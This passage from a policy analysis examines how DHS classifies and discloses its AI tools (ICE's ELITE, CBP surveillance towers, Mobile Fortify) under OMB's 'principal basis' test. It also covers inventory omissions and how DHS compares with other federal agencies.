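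DHS has not published how ELITE calculates the score. *From Records to Raids* (Engelberg-Nolan, Haberman and Brosnan, 2026), a legal analysis of the tool, notes that the public also lacks information on ELITE's accuracy, its exact data sources and the safeguards around human review. Some answers may come from a lawsuit by the advocacy group Just Futures Law seeking ICE's records on Palantir tools (404 Media, *Immigrant Rights Lawyers File Lawsuit Over Palantir's ELITE*).

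### What counts as "a principal basis"?

Under M-25-21, DHS can't exempt a tool merely because an officer looks at its output, but OMB also accepts that AI can contribute to a sensitive decision without being a principal basis for it. These two rules are consistent if the test is how much the officer relies on the output. For example, an officer who approves every ELITE lead without checking it relies on the tool completely, while one who uses a lead only to find the right warrant, and then reads the warrant, relies on the tool very little.

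The word "a" also matters because a decision can have more than one principal basis. Just Security argued in January 2025 that the AI output need only be an important factor, not the main one. That is the more natural reading. When ICE goes to someone's home, an immigration record or warrant may determine whom officers look for, while the address determines which home they visit. Both could be principal bases for the visit.

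The Biden administration's definition of rights-impacting AI already used the phrase, but only for decisions "concerning a specific individual or entity". M-25-21 has no such limit and requires only that the decision have a significant effect on someone's rights. The current rules may therefore cover the choice of a neighborhood more clearly than the old ones did.

### Froude's objection to human review

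Froude, a research analyst at the legal organization Democracy Forward, argues that people cannot review an AI output without being influenced by it. By the time an officer sees the output, the system has already selected its sources and left out other information. The officer also can't forget the system's suggestion, so it becomes part of the basis for what happens next.

Froude's main example is CBP's Autonomous Surveillance Tower, made by the defense company Anduril. The tower monitors the border, identifies moving objects that are probably people and alerts agents. DHS exempts it because "the AI merely alerts to the presence of an item". She replies that agents can't watch the whole border themselves, so the alerts determine where armed officers go.

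The argument about influence is too broad. If any influence on an officer made AI a principal basis for a decision, a search engine would be high-impact whenever an officer used it on a case, and OMB's distinction between contributing to a decision and being a principal basis for it would be meaningless. OMB does warn that AI can create risks even when it "merely informs" a decision, but it says this in its explanation of risk, not in its definition of high-impact AI.

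Froude's argument about selection is stronger, though the tower may not be the best example of it. An agent who receives an alert can look at the camera image. If it shows a person crossing the border, the image is a good reason to send a patrol, and the agent would have sent one after spotting the same person without AI. Froude would be right about the tower if agents sent patrols based on the alert alone. An ELITE map is harder to check because an officer can't tell from a cluster of pins who lives there.

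### The best case for DHS

The best argument for DHS is that OMB wanted agencies to judge each use in context. When OMB asked for comments on its draft of the Biden-era rules in late 2023, some people warned that the definitions could cover harmless tools. OMB replied in *Guidance on Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use* (2024) that risk from AI is "heavily context dependent". It gave the example of a program that summarizes text, which needs very different testing for news articles than for applications for veterans' benefits. M-25-21 likewise tells agencies to consider "the AI's specific output" when they decide whether a tool is high-impact.

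Copying an address from a warrant looks like clerical work. If an ICE clerk typed the addresses into a database, few people would call the typing a principal basis for an arrest, even though a typo could send officers to the wrong house. Applying full safeguards to every tool that saves officers some reading would also take staff away from overseeing tools like Mobile Fortify, where an error is more dangerous and harder to notice. DHS classed Mobile Fortify as high-impact even though an officer makes the final decision, so the department does not automatically exempt a tool because a human reviews its output.

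This is a good defense of the tool DHS describes in its entry, but not of using an AI-generated score to choose which neighborhoods to send officers to.

### How the government reads the phrase for hiring

The most detailed official interpretation of "a principal basis" is in an August 2026 memo by Scott Kupor, director of the Office of Personnel Management (OPM). The memo, *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Federal Hiring Process* (Kupor, 2026), is for agencies that use AI to evaluate job applicants. Kupor wants agencies to use more AI in hiring. He wrote the memo in consultation with OMB, but it gives OPM's views on hiring and does not bind DHS on law enforcement.

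Kupor sets conditions for treating a hiring tool as not high-impact. The test is "functional, not formal", so an agency has to identify what actually justified the decision. A tool that summarizes applications is generally not a principal basis for the decision if the official reads the underlying documents, would reach the same result from them alone and cites them to justify it. The agency should also check samples of the tool's work for accuracy. If officials simply approve what the tool produces, the agency must treat the tool as high-impact.

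Scores get closer scrutiny. If an official can't trace how the AI reached a score, the score is probably a principal basis for the decision, even if the official signs off on it. Kupor also warns that when an agency uses statistics meant for evaluating a program to make decisions about individuals, that is a new use of AI and needs its own assessment.

Applied to DHS's tools, OPM's test would give different answers for different functions.

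| Function | What an officer could check | Likely result under OPM's test |
|---|---|---|
| ELITE's address extraction | The warrant or criminal record | Exempt if officers read the document before acting |
| ELITE's address score, if AI produces it | The calculation and its sources, if ELITE shows them | High-impact if officers act on a score they can't trace |
| Surveillance tower alerts | The camera image | Exempt if agents look at the image before sending a patrol |

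The first result supports DHS if officers actually do what the entry says. The second is a serious problem for DHS because OPM wrote its test to encourage AI use, and a tool that fails such a permissive test would very likely fail a stricter one.

OPM's test also suggests that an exemption can go out of date. ICE may have approved ELITE for extracting addresses, and officers may later have started using it to find dense areas. If ICE's use of the tool has changed, DHS's chief AI officer should revisit the exemption.

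### How far do people defer to automated advice?

DHS exempts these tools on the assumption that officers will notice when the AI is wrong. Research on other professions suggests they often may not. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch et al., 2023), 27 radiologists graded 50 mammograms alongside suggestions presented as AI-generated, some of which were deliberately wrong. The most experienced radiologists graded about 82% of the scans correctly when the suggestion was right, but only about 46% when it was wrong. The least experienced fell from about 80% to about 20%.

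Everyone grading the mammograms could see the scans, so access to the source did not guarantee an independent judgment. The result may not fully apply to ELITE, since grading a mammogram takes more judgment than reading an address. It applies better to face matches and address scores, where the right answer is less obvious.

*Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2023) reports three experiments in the Netherlands with more than 2,800 participants, including 1,345 civil servants. Participants were no more likely to follow a prediction from an algorithm than the same prediction from a human expert. This counts against the idea that officers will obey anything a computer tells them, but it helps DHS less than it might seem, because people can also rely too much on a human expert.

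Dratsch and colleagues tested whether wrong advice makes people perform worse, while Alon-Barkat and Busuioc tested whether people give advice more weight when it comes from an algorithm. The first question is closer to the one DHS has to answer. DHS could do so by adding some wrong addresses to ELITE in a training exercise and counting how many the officers caught. It could also publish how often officers reject the tool's leads, although a low rejection rate could mean either that the leads are good or that officers don't check them.

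Experience made a large difference among the radiologists, and many ICE officers are new. Five ICE officials told Loftus (2026), for *ICE Gave New Hires Access to Restricted Info on Palantir App*, that ELITE comes standard on every deportation officer's phone. An officer hired in ICE's recent surge said it was among the first apps new officers receive and that they can use it before their background checks are complete. ICE added more than 12,000 employees in that surge and cut its training curriculum.

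DHS therefore relies on these officers to catch ELITE's mistakes, but the exemption means ICE doesn't have to meet OMB's requirement to train them on the tool. ICE may train them anyway, but it doesn't have to report doing so. The exemption also removes the duty to test the tool and monitor it for harm, the usual way to find out whether officers' checks work.

Engelberg-Nolan and colleagues point to another law that might give people some protection, the Computer Matching and Privacy Protection Act. It can require an agency to notify people and let them verify information before it uses matched records against them. But it is unclear whether ELITE counts as a "matching program" under the Act, and they found no sign that ICE had notified anyone.

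### The 2024 downgrades

DHS was already reading "a principal basis" narrowly under the Biden administration. According to New America, DHS first classed 33% of the AI uses in its 2024 inventory as affecting rights or safety, then cut the share to 20%. The inventory listed 198 uses, so DHS downgraded about 26 and left about 39 in the stricter classes. Just Security also counted 39. DHS's final share was still higher than the 13% average at other agencies, as expected for a department that does so much law enforcement.

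Just Security reported that DHS first presumed that every immigration-related use of AI affected rights, then withdrew that presumption in many cases after applying the "principal basis" test. It often reasoned that a person would review the output. DHS used that argument for a CBP system that distinguishes people from animals and vehicles at the border, much as it now does for the surveillance tower. It also used it for ICE tools that translate and extract information from emails and phones.

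Just Security considered the original presumption correct because the risks of an AI tool depend on the operation it serves. Classifying tools this way would make the rule simple, but it would also put a program that fixes the formatting of immigration forms in the same class as one that helps choose whom to detain. Case-by-case review is more accurate if agencies do it honestly and explain the results.

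DHS has sometimes reversed a decision to exempt a tool. In its 2024 inventory, it decided that a real-time translation tool under development at ICE did not affect rights. By January 2026, it listed what appears to be the same tool as high-impact.

### The mid-2026 downgrades

DHS moved a few more tools from high-impact to exempt in the mid-2026 update. FedScoop described two of them, and DHS explained only one.

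CBP downgraded its "Traveler Self-Service Mobile Identity" tool without giving a reason, and erased the safeguard answers it had previously published. Tom Bowman of the Center for Democracy & Technology called this perhaps "the most troubling entry in the set", because CBP had done the work and then deleted the evidence of it. Agencies don't have to provide those answers for exempt tools, so the deletion did not break the reporting rules. CBP may have kept the safeguards in place, but the public can no longer see what they were.

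The missing reason is a more serious problem. CBP could have a good one, for example if travelers choose to use the tool and an officer still checks their documents in the normal way. In that case, the tool's output might not be a principal basis for admitting them. The written finding that M-25-21 requires should already contain an explanation, and on the better reading of the memo, DHS has to publish a summary of it. Unless DHS published one elsewhere or the law prevented it from doing so, it did not meet that requirement for this tool.

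DHS did explain its downgrade of the Consular Consolidated Database, which US Citizenship and Immigration Services officers use to screen visa applications. The department said the tool works as an advanced search function for applicants' data and that its outputs are not a principal basis for any decision. Bowman told FedScoop that a written justification like this is "the minimum standard every downgrade should meet".

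The explanation is convincing for a search that retrieves an applicant's file by name, but the tool also uses face recognition to detect fraud. Suppose it matches an applicant's photograph to an earlier application under a different name. An officer who compares the photographs, checks both files and questions the applicant has independent grounds for a decision. But if the officer rejects the application solely because of the match, the match is a principal basis for the rejection, and the tool is high-impact even if DHS calls it a search function.

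## What does the inventory leave out?

Outsiders can dispute how DHS classified ELITE and the other exempt tools because those tools have inventory entries, but they can't do so for a tool with no entry. DHS may lawfully omit some AI, such as AI in national security systems, but other omissions had no recorded reason. In early 2025, DHS's inspector general, the department's internal watchdog, said DHS had left 66 AI uses out of its reporting. DHS has since published a much longer inventory, and the three ICE systems that made news in September and October 2026 are not clear evidence of new omissions.

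### What DHS may lawfully leave out

OMB treats the permitted omissions differently. It still receives information about some of the systems that the public can't see.

| Kind of system | What OMB receives | What the public sees |
|---|---|---|
| AI in national security systems or intelligence agencies | Nothing | Nothing |
| Basic and applied research | Nothing, unless the agency plans to use the result or the AI already influences decisions about people | The same |
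| AI that the law protects from disclosure | The full entry | Nothing, or an entry with some fields removed |
| Common office uses of commercial AI | A list of uses | The same list |
| Software that is not AI | Nothing | Nothing |

The first row covers DHS's Office of Intelligence and Analysis, which belongs to the intelligence community. Just Security reported that this office had developed AI tools, including some to analyze Americans' social media posts, and might be using them. ICE would have to report a similar tool to OMB.

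For ICE and CBP, the most important ground for withholding AI use cases is that law enforcement information is sensitive. In a statement quoted by Hendrix, DHS says its inventory covers "unclassified and non-sensitive AI use cases". That wording is looser than OMB's rule, which lets DHS withhold information only if publishing it would conflict with the law or government-wide policy. Agencies also tell OMB, on the form they submit, whether to keep each use case off the public list, so OMB can count the tools DHS withholds even though the public can't.

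CBP has claimed sensitivity broadly. In the December 2024 inventory, it gave the same answer about risks for every tool that affected rights or safety and had no extension of the compliance deadline. It said the information "may be law enforcement sensitive" and that DHS was still reviewing what it could disclose. One of these tools was CBP One, a phone app for people seeking asylum at the border. Just Security pointed out that DHS had published extensive details about the app's AI in a privacy assessment several months earlier, so at least some of the information was already public.

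CBP did list these tools, so the public lost only details about them. But CBP gave the same answer for every tool, which suggests that it had not yet decided what was sensitive in each case. The Justice Department was more careful with its own inventory. It said that it applied the standard in the Freedom of Information Act and leaned toward releasing part of an entry rather than withholding all of it (DOJ, 2025).

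### The inspector general's 66 missing uses

The inspector general's audit examined whether DHS had developed and applied policies for governing AI. ExecutiveGov's *Audit Flags DHS for Insufficient Governance of AI Use* reports that the audit was released on January 30, 2025. The auditors credited DHS with appointing a chief AI officer, issuing guidance and setting up working groups. They also found that DHS had written an AI strategy in 2020 without a plan for carrying it out, and that its privacy and civil rights offices lacked the resources to oversee AI properly.

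Press accounts describe the 66 missing uses slightly differently. Nextgov reported that they "were initially omitted from mandatory reporting" and included ICE's face recognition system. The word "initially" suggests that DHS reported at least some of them later. EconoTimes described them as uses on the department's internal list that DHS had excluded from public reporting without formal justification. By that description, DHS may have had good reasons for some omissions without writing them down.

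Either way, DHS could not show that it was right to leave these uses out. According to Biometric Update's *DHS’s compliance with AI privacy, civil liberties requirements lacking, IG says*, the auditors found that DHS and its components had no "formalized process to identify, review, and validate data" for their AI reporting. Biometric Update's *DHS struggles to implement AI strategy amid federal policy shifts* reports that DHS documented 13 other use cases at least a year late.

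The 66 missing uses nearly equal the 67 that DHS listed in its 2023 inventory. If the auditors compared the internal list with that inventory, DHS had published about half of the uses it knew about. The December 2024 inventory listed 158 active uses, an increase of 91. Adding all 66 missing uses would account for almost three-quarters of that increase, but it is unclear how many DHS added.

The inspector general made 20 recommendations. Nextgov's *DHS must do more to appropriately govern AI, watchdog finds* (2025) reports that one was that components adopt the department's process "to identify, assess and track AI use cases". Others were that DHS improve its privacy reviews and finish a framework for assessing AI's risks to civil rights. DHS agreed with the findings, but it is unclear how many recommendations it has carried out.

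DHS shows some signs of progress. Its October 2024 guidance directly addresses the missing process by putting a manager in each component in charge of that component's inventory. DHS wrote the guidance only about three months before the audit came out, so the auditors may have had little chance to see whether it worked. The inventory also now includes ICE's face recognition. Nextgov found three such ICE services in the January 2026 inventory, and Hendrix counted at least 23 tools across DHS that use face recognition or related biometrics.

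Civil rights oversight seems to have weakened. The auditors wanted the civil rights office to have enough resources to monitor AI, but Hendrix writes that the Trump administration has "severely diminished" the office. The most direct way to check whether DHS still omits tools without a reason would be for the inspector general to compare the internal and public lists again.

### ICE's internal list

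More evidence of omissions comes from a Freedom of Information Act lawsuit. Just Futures Law's *Reining in AI Surveillance* explains that the group, Pangea Legal Services and Mijente sued on October 4, 2024 for records of how DHS and its components use AI. Mackler's *Immigration as a Test Case for Executive AI Governance* (2026) reports that the records show ICE operating roughly 42 AI tools in May 2024, when the public inventory listed 23.

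The comparison may mix figures from two dates. Immigration Impact says ICE had 23 uses in the 2024 inventory, which DHS did not publish until December of that year. In May, the available inventory was the 2023 version, which listed 39 uses across all of DHS's immigration agencies. If ICE had fewer than 23 of those, the gap in May was larger than Mackler says. But ICE may also have dropped some of the 42 tools before December, in which case part of the difference would not be due to omissions from the inventory.

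The internal list may also have included tools that ICE wasn't using. CBP's list in the same records had about 75 systems, of which 62 were active. If the same share of ICE's tools were active, ICE was using about 35, still 12 more than the 23 it listed publicly. Some of the unlisted tools could have been research projects, common office software or tools that DHS could lawfully withhold. The gap is a good reason to ask ICE for an explanation, but it doesn't show how many violations there were.

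CBP's public figure now nearly matches its internal one. Mackler found about 60 active uses on the agency's public page. ICE's public total has also grown, to 51 entries in January 2026. Some of the roughly two dozen uses that ICE added after July 2025 may be tools already on its internal list in 2024. Anyone with the released records could check this by comparing the tool names in them with the January entries.

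The 19-tool difference between ICE's two totals probably overlaps with the inspector general's 66, so adding the two counts would probably exaggerate the problem. The auditors looked at the whole department, including ICE, and at least one of the 66 was an ICE system. But Mackler and Nextgov don't name enough tools to show how large the overlap is. If both counts are right, DHS left out between 66 and 85 different uses, depending on how many of the 19 ICE tools are among the 66.

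### Entries that came late

A yearly inventory is always somewhat out of date. OMB encourages agencies to update their inventories during the year but requires only the revision tied to the April 2026 deadline. A tool that an agency starts using just after publication can therefore go unlisted for most of a year. Officers began using Mobile Fortify in May 2025, and the app first appeared in the inventory the following January, a delay that was probably within the rules. The public learned of the app earlier only because 404 Media had reported on it, as FedScoop noted.

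ICE's translation tool was never missing from the inventory, but in January 2026 ICE still listed it as pre-deployment. ICE later gave the tool's start date as June 2025, about seven months earlier. The inventory's yearly schedule does not explain this discrepancy.

The date is ambiguous because OMB's form has a single field for either the day a tool became operational or the day its pilot began. ICE may have started a pilot in June 2025 and moved to full deployment in 2026. In that case, it was allowed to leave the safeguard questions blank in January, but it should have listed the tool as a pilot. The January entry was therefore wrong whichever event the date refers to. ICE could resolve the ambiguity by giving a separate date for full deployment.

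### Entries that disappeared

DHS deleted AskTSA from the inventory in the mid-2026 update and gave no reason. The program sorted travelers' questions and summarized their concerns for human agents. TSA had used it since December 2024, according to FedScoop.

If TSA had stopped using AskTSA, it would have been clearer for DHS to mark it as retired, as it did with four other tools in the same update. OMB also lets an agency remove an entry from an earlier year if it no longer meets the criteria for inclusion. DHS might have decided that AskTSA was not AI, but that seems unlikely because the program summarizes what people write.

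More plausibly, DHS now treats AskTSA as common office software, which it lists separately. OMB's 20 common uses include sorting incoming emails and managing requests to an internal help desk. AskTSA resembles both, although it handles questions from the public. DHS had little reason to hide such a harmless program, so a clerical decision is more likely than concealment. DHS should still explain deletions, because readers otherwise can't tell a harmless one from the removal of a tool that affects people's rights.

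Even the word "retired" can be misleading. *Five Findings from an Analysis* (Shah, 2025), by the director of Just Futures Law, found that DHS had ended some of the uses listed as retired in its December 2024 inventory, but had removed others because it decided they were not AI. Officers could still be using the tools that DHS reclassified. Removing them is proper if DHS is right about how they work, and GAO did find a tool in an earlier inventory that was not AI. But DHS should then label the entry "not AI", since most readers will take "retired" to mean that the tool is no longer used.

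It can be hard to establish whether a tool is still in use, as with Asylum Text Analytics, which US Citizenship and Immigration Services used to flag asylum applications for extra scrutiny. Shah wrote that DHS had shut it down by the end of 2024, but Mackler, writing in August 2026, described it as one of the systems "already operating". She relied partly on records from the lawsuit, so she may have been describing past use. Or the agency may have brought the tool back. Asylum seekers can't tell from their own cases, because the agency does not inform applicants when an algorithm flags them, according to its training materials.

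### Are recently reported ICE systems missing?

Wilkinson learned through a public records request that the inventory lists STELLA, ICE's planned AI platform, as "ICE Enterprise AI Assistant". Someone who searched the inventory for "STELLA" would find nothing and could wrongly conclude that ICE had left it out.

ICE's developers could, for example, use the STELLA platform to experiment with retrieval-augmented generation, in which a language model looks up documents and uses them to answer a question. ICE says it may update STELLA's entry or add new ones as its teams start building. Those additions will matter more than the current entry, because readers would learn very little from a single line about STELLA if ICE used it to build a tool for choosing whom to arrest.

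The second system is a monitoring service from Thomson Reuters Special Services. *ICE awards contested, controversial surveillance contract to Thomson Reuters* (Wilkinson, 2026) reports that ICE awarded the company a $125 million contract in September to monitor one million people. In its request to industry, ICE mentioned court records, social media posts, international travel and location data as possible sources. It said the purpose was "identifying potentially criminal and fraudulent behavior before crime and fraud can materialize".

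Timing alone can explain why the mid-2026 update would not include this contract. OMB counts a tool as pre-deployment while an agency is still buying it, so ICE can list a tool before signing a contract. But ICE did not announce its plan to buy the service from Thomson Reuters until July, after DHS had apparently finished the file. ICE withdrew that plan in August and made the award in September. The next yearly inventory will be a better test.

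Even then, ICE will have to list the service only if it uses AI. A program that learns from past cases to predict who will commit fraud would be AI, but one that sends an alert whenever a monitored person's name appears in a new court record could run entirely on rules written by people. ICE's stated purpose sounds more like prediction, though it doesn't show how the service works. If the service uses AI to forecast crime or monitor social media, OMB would presume it to be high-impact, and ICE would have to apply the minimum practices or document why the service was exempt.

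The new contract replaces one that the technology company CACI held from September 2020 to March 2025. CACI's system also had to be able to monitor one million people, and ICE committed about $106 million to it. If the system used AI, timing could not explain its absence from the inventories that DHS published between 2022 and 2024. But it is difficult to tell whether one of those inventories included it under a general description, because OMB added a field for vendors' names only in the 2025 form, and Shah found that contract numbers in the December 2024 inventory were often missing or wrong.

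When Wilkinson asked DHS how it would prevent misuse of the new service, it said it would "not comment on law enforcement sensitive methods." DHS may still list the service in the inventory. It also refused to discuss the technology behind Mobile Fortify with reporters, but three months later it named the app's vendor in the January entry.

ICE is also connecting its existing tools. *ICE builds common data and AI layer as biometric enforcement expands* (Kimery, 2026) reports that the agency is building a shared layer of data and AI across its enforcement systems and has deployed 12 AI applications. A product called MuleSoft links data from ICE's investigative and deportation branches. Software that only moves records between databases isn't AI under OMB's rules, so ICE may not need an inventory entry for that part of the project.

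All 12 applications could already be among the 51 entries ICE had in the inventory in January. OMB requires agencies to list AI even when it is embedded in a larger system, unless an exception applies. ICE could show whether the 12 are listed by publishing their names as they appear in the inventory.

Even complete entries for all 12 tools might not show how the tools work together. The form has a field for the name of the system a tool runs on, which readers could use to group some related tools, but no field for which tools exchange data. If ICE connected a tool like ELITE to new sources of addresses, the tool could lead officers to many more people while its description in the inventory stayed almost the same.

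## How does DHS compare with other federal agencies?

DHS is not unusually secretive by federal standards. In early 2026 it disclosed more about its safeguards than the Justice Department, the only other department with many law enforcement tools. It had also published several inventories before the Small Business Administration released its first. But DHS exempts far more tools from the safeguards than other agencies report exempting, and an error in one of its tools can put someone in detention.

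### The government-wide inventory for 2025

OMB combines the agencies' inventories into one public file. The 2025 file contains 3,611 use cases, including tools that agencies have retired or not yet deployed, but excluding the everyday office software that they report in separate lists. Agencies classed 445 of the use cases, or 12.3%, as high-impact. Brookings and Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026) both give these totals, but Brookings counts 41 reporting agencies and Government Executive counts 56.

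AI Analytics' *The Federal AI Use Case Inventory*, an outside group's reconstruction of OMB's file, breaks the totals down by agency. The shares and the "all others" row below are calculated from its counts.

| Agency | All entries | High-impact | Share high-impact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Veterans Affairs (VA) | 367 | 215 | 59% |
| Justice | 314 | 114 | 36% |
| Homeland Security | 238 | 55 | 23% |
| Energy | 340 | 29 | 9% |
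| Health and Human Services (HHS) | 447 | 2 | 0.4% |
| NASA | 425 | 1 | 0.2% |
| All others | 1,480 | 29 | 2% |
| Total | 3,611 | 445 | 12% |

DHS's share is almost twice the government average, but the average is a poor benchmark because agencies do such different work. NASA alone lowers the average. It went from 18 entries in 2024 to 425 in 2025, mostly because it began listing research projects, its spokeswoman told FedScoop (*Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*).

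Comparing only law enforcement tools is fairer. DHS classed 35 of its 86 law enforcement tools (41%) as high-impact, while other agencies, mainly DOJ, classed 95 of their 199 (48%) that way. If DHS had matched their rate, it would have classed about six more tools as high-impact. This small difference may only reflect what the tools do, since "law enforcement" covers both face recognition and software that transcribes interviews.

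### Is DHS's use of exemptions unusual?

The difference in exemptions is much larger. Federal agencies put 110 entries in the category "presumed high-impact but determined not". DHS had 49 of them, including three that were no longer active. DHS therefore accounted for 45% of the government's declared exemptions but less than 7% of the government's entries. It exempted 21% of its inventory, compared with under 2% for all other agencies combined.

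Part of this gap probably comes from DHS being more candid. An agency can label a tool "not high-impact" without acknowledging that OMB presumes that category of tool to be high-impact. HHS plans to have generative AI read scholarship essays from future nurses and "do the first cut at scoring". According to FedScoop's *Fewer than 1% of HHS’s AI uses are ‘high impact’*, HHS did not list this tool even as presumed high-impact. If DHS had labeled ELITE the same way, its exemption count would have been lower and readers would have had less reason to question the decision.

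DHS's reasoning is also common at other agencies. HHS exempted 13 tools, including a Palantir system that extracts information about the parents of children separated from their families at the border. HHS had classed the system as affecting safety in 2024. It said the system was "narrowly focused on extracting key data points" and that its outputs were not a principal basis for decisions. DHS makes almost the same argument for ELITE, another Palantir tool.

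Brookings matched more than 1,000 use cases between the 2024 and 2025 inventories. Agencies kept about 85% of the riskier ones in the stricter class and downgraded 32. They downgraded more than half of those 32 because the output was not "the principal basis" for a decision. The wording in M-25-21 is "a principal basis", so officials who read this as "the principal basis" will exempt some tools that the rules cover.

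Classification also varies within DHS. Brookings found that ICE exempted tools whose output was not the principal basis for a decision, while CBP classed such tools as high-impact and noted that the output was not the "sole basis" for action. Although CBP did exempt its surveillance towers, the contrast suggests that a tool's classification at DHS depends partly on which component fills in the form.

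### How complete are the safeguard answers?

According to Brookings, more than 85% of deployed high-impact tools across the government lacked some required information about safeguards. Brookings counted an answer of "in progress" as missing if the agency was already using the tool. By that measure, ICE's January entry for Mobile Fortify had the same problem as most others. Brookings doesn't break this figure down by agency, so its analysis doesn't show whether DHS did better or worse than average.

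AI Analytics found that agencies had left each safeguard question blank for about 71% of the 445 high-impact entries. That figure makes the typical agency look worse than it was, partly because it includes pilots and tools in development, for which agencies don't have to answer the questions. Nearly half of the entries also belong to VA, which seems to have added the safeguard questions to its inventory only in April. If OMB's file contains the earlier version of VA's inventory, VA accounts for 215 of the roughly 318 entries with blanks, and the other agencies answered for 127 of their 230 high-impact tools, or 55%.

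DHS probably did better than that. Hendrix estimates that just over 80% of the safeguard fields were blank across all 238 DHS entries, which implies that DHS gave answers for around 45 of its 55 high-impact tools. The calculation is rough, and many of those answers were only "in progress". Even so, DHS is unlikely to have left more questions blank than its peers.

Appeals were the weakest area across agencies. Agencies reported an established appeal process for only 16 of the 445 tools, and for 34 they said an appeal did not apply. TSA's "not applicable" for Answer Engine is still hard to justify, but many other agencies gave the same answer.

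### The Justice Department and the FBI

DOJ is the closest comparison for DHS because 170 of DOJ's AI inventory entries, more than half, support law enforcement. In January 2026 the FBI, which is part of DOJ, listed nine deployed high-impact tools, including face recognition and automatic vehicle identification. It had not completed the required safeguards for any of them, according to FedScoop's *FBI expands AI-powered biometric, facial recognition capabilities, inventory shows* (2026). Vendors that the FBI did not name built eight of the nine. ICE also had not completed safeguards for Mobile Fortify and its license plate tool, but DHS named NEC as Mobile Fortify's vendor.

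Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology told FedScoop that DOJ's inventory was less transparent than DHS's. He criticized DOJ for a "complete lack of any reporting" on its safeguards for the second year in a row. That may be slightly too strong, since FEDagent's *DOJ Expands AI Use for Law Enforcement* reports that some DOJ agencies described their assessments as in progress. But DOJ had said in January 2025 that more information on how it reduced risks would be "forthcoming", and a year later it had provided little.

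Some of DOJ's descriptions also gave very little detail. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) found that the department described one FBI tool's output only as "text", so a reader can't tell whether the tool writes summaries or names suspects.

DHS and DOJ differ most clearly in how they reported their risk scores. DOJ uses a tool called PATTERN to predict whether prisoners will reoffend, and the results have helped determine who is eligible for early release. Brookings found what appears to be the same tool listed twice in DOJ's inventory. One office classed it as high-impact and another did not, and neither entry described any safeguards. ICE classed a similar tool, the Hurricane Score, as high-impact and answered every safeguard question. Some of the answers were unsatisfying, but critics could at least examine them.

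DOJ does better than DHS in one respect, since it classes a larger share of its tools as high-impact. But nine of the 32 downgrades Brookings found involved DOJ law enforcement tools, including one that helps FBI field offices decide which threats to look at first.

The FBI's public list also seems to be well behind its use of AI. In August, its chief AI officer said it had 139 approved use cases, compared with 50 in the January inventory, according to FedScoop's *FBI is using much more AI than what it previously disclosed* (2026). The FBI may have approved many of the additional 89 after January, and a spokesperson said new approvals would appear in the next annual inventory, so the difference doesn't prove that the FBI hid them. The rest of the gap could have the same explanations as the one between ICE's internal and public lists in 2024.

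More worryingly, all three entries the FBI clearly labeled as face recognition had start dates in 2025, although it had reportedly used the technology for years. These could be new systems, but if they are old ones, the FBI took much longer to disclose them than ICE took to list Mobile Fortify.

### The 2023 baseline and the Small Business Administration

Incomplete inventories are an old problem. A December 2023 GAO review found only five of 20 inventories complete. It covered about 1,200 current and planned uses of AI from fiscal year 2022, only about 200 of which were in use. GAO gave DHS the same recommendation, word for word, as it gave the departments of Agriculture, Commerce, Energy and others, so DHS's faults at that time were typical.

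SBA published no inventory at all until March 12, 2026, about six weeks after that year's deadline. According to GAO's *AI in Small Business Contracting* (May 2026), SBA officials believed from 2021 to 2023 that they had nothing to report, although the agency was using machine learning to look for fraud in pandemic loans. They had asked only the chief information officer's staff about AI. In 2024, SBA drew up an internal list of 21 use cases and announced on its website that it would publish an inventory by December, but did not. By the time GAO asked why, the staff responsible had left and nobody had documented their decisions.

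SBA's first public inventory had seven entries, all in early development. The agency reported no high-impact tools, so its long delay in publishing probably did less harm than omitting a single tool like Mobile Fortify would have. SBA shows how badly an agency can fail to publish an inventory, but it is a weak benchmark for DHS.

SBA's failure stemmed from a lack of process, and DHS's inspector general found a similar problem in the audit that identified the department's 66 missing uses. Both agencies had internal lists that they did not fully publish, and neither could document why. Poor record-keeping is therefore a plausible explanation for many of DHS's omissions, although some may have been deliberate.

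### Who updated their inventories after the April deadline?

Several agencies posted new versions around the April 3 deadline. FedScoop reviewed them that month.

| Agency | Updated inventory | Main changes or gaps |
|---|---|---|
| VA | By mid-April | Filled in the safeguard fields for 90 deployed high-impact tools; moved four others back to development or retired them |
| Labor | By mid-April | One high-impact tool; said all safeguards were in place |
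| NASA | By mid-April | One high-impact tool; monitoring and independent review unfinished |
| State | By mid-April | Retired one high-impact tool; no appeal information for the other two |
| Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) | April and May | Downgraded one tool; safeguards unfinished for another |
| Energy | By mid-April | Downgraded two uses of Microsoft's Copilot assistant |
| DHS | Mid-July | Filled in most answers; downgraded or retired several tools |
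| Justice | None by August | None |

EPA's *Artificial Intelligence Use Case Inventory* (2026) lists revised files from April 7 and May 4. HHS, Commerce and Transportation had still posted nothing when FedScoop checked.

These updates make DHS look slow but not exceptional. DHS took over three months longer than VA, even though VA had far more deployed high-impact tools to address. The partial shutdown explains some of that delay. DOJ still had not published an update in August.

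Like DHS, the Department of Energy downgraded a tool, Copilot, around the deadline. That decision is easy to defend if staff use Copilot for drafting and searching, but CBP's downgrade of its traveler identity tool needs more explanation.

An update also doesn't guarantee that an agency has complied. A NASA spokesperson told FedScoop that the agency's one high-impact tool had the proper guardrails, but NASA's inventory listed the tool's monitoring as in progress and its independent review as incomplete. DHS's statement that monitoring of Mobile Fortify is "sufficient" warrants similar caution.

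### Unusually opaque, or unusually consequential?

The evidence suggests that DHS stands out more for the consequences of its AI use than for its lapses in transparency. It shares its main faults with other agencies: unfinished safeguards, vague descriptions, late updates and exemptions justified in only a sentence or two. Schneier on Security makes the same complaints about the government as a whole, where descriptions are typically one sentence long and agencies apply the high-impact label inconsistently. AI Analytics identified 24 entries with details withheld, of which none were from DHS and 15 were from NASA. That count can't include tools that an agency kept off the public list entirely, so it is only weak evidence of openness.

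The number of exemptions is the best argument that DHS differs from other agencies. Even if other agencies understate theirs, DHS has exempted almost as many tools as it has classed as high-impact, and some of the exempted tools help officers decide where to go and whom to look for. An outsider can't tell how much of the gap between DHS and other agencies comes from DHS's candor and how much from a generous reading of the rules. OMB could find out by checking how many of a sample of tools that other agencies labeled "not high-impact" belonged in a presumed high-impact category.

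Like DHS, other agencies use AI that can do serious harm. VA uses AI to help review colonoscopies and breast exams, where a missed cancer could be fatal. But a VA patient, unlike someone whose face an ICE officer scans on the street, has chosen to seek care, has a doctor who wants the right answer, and can ask for a second opinion.

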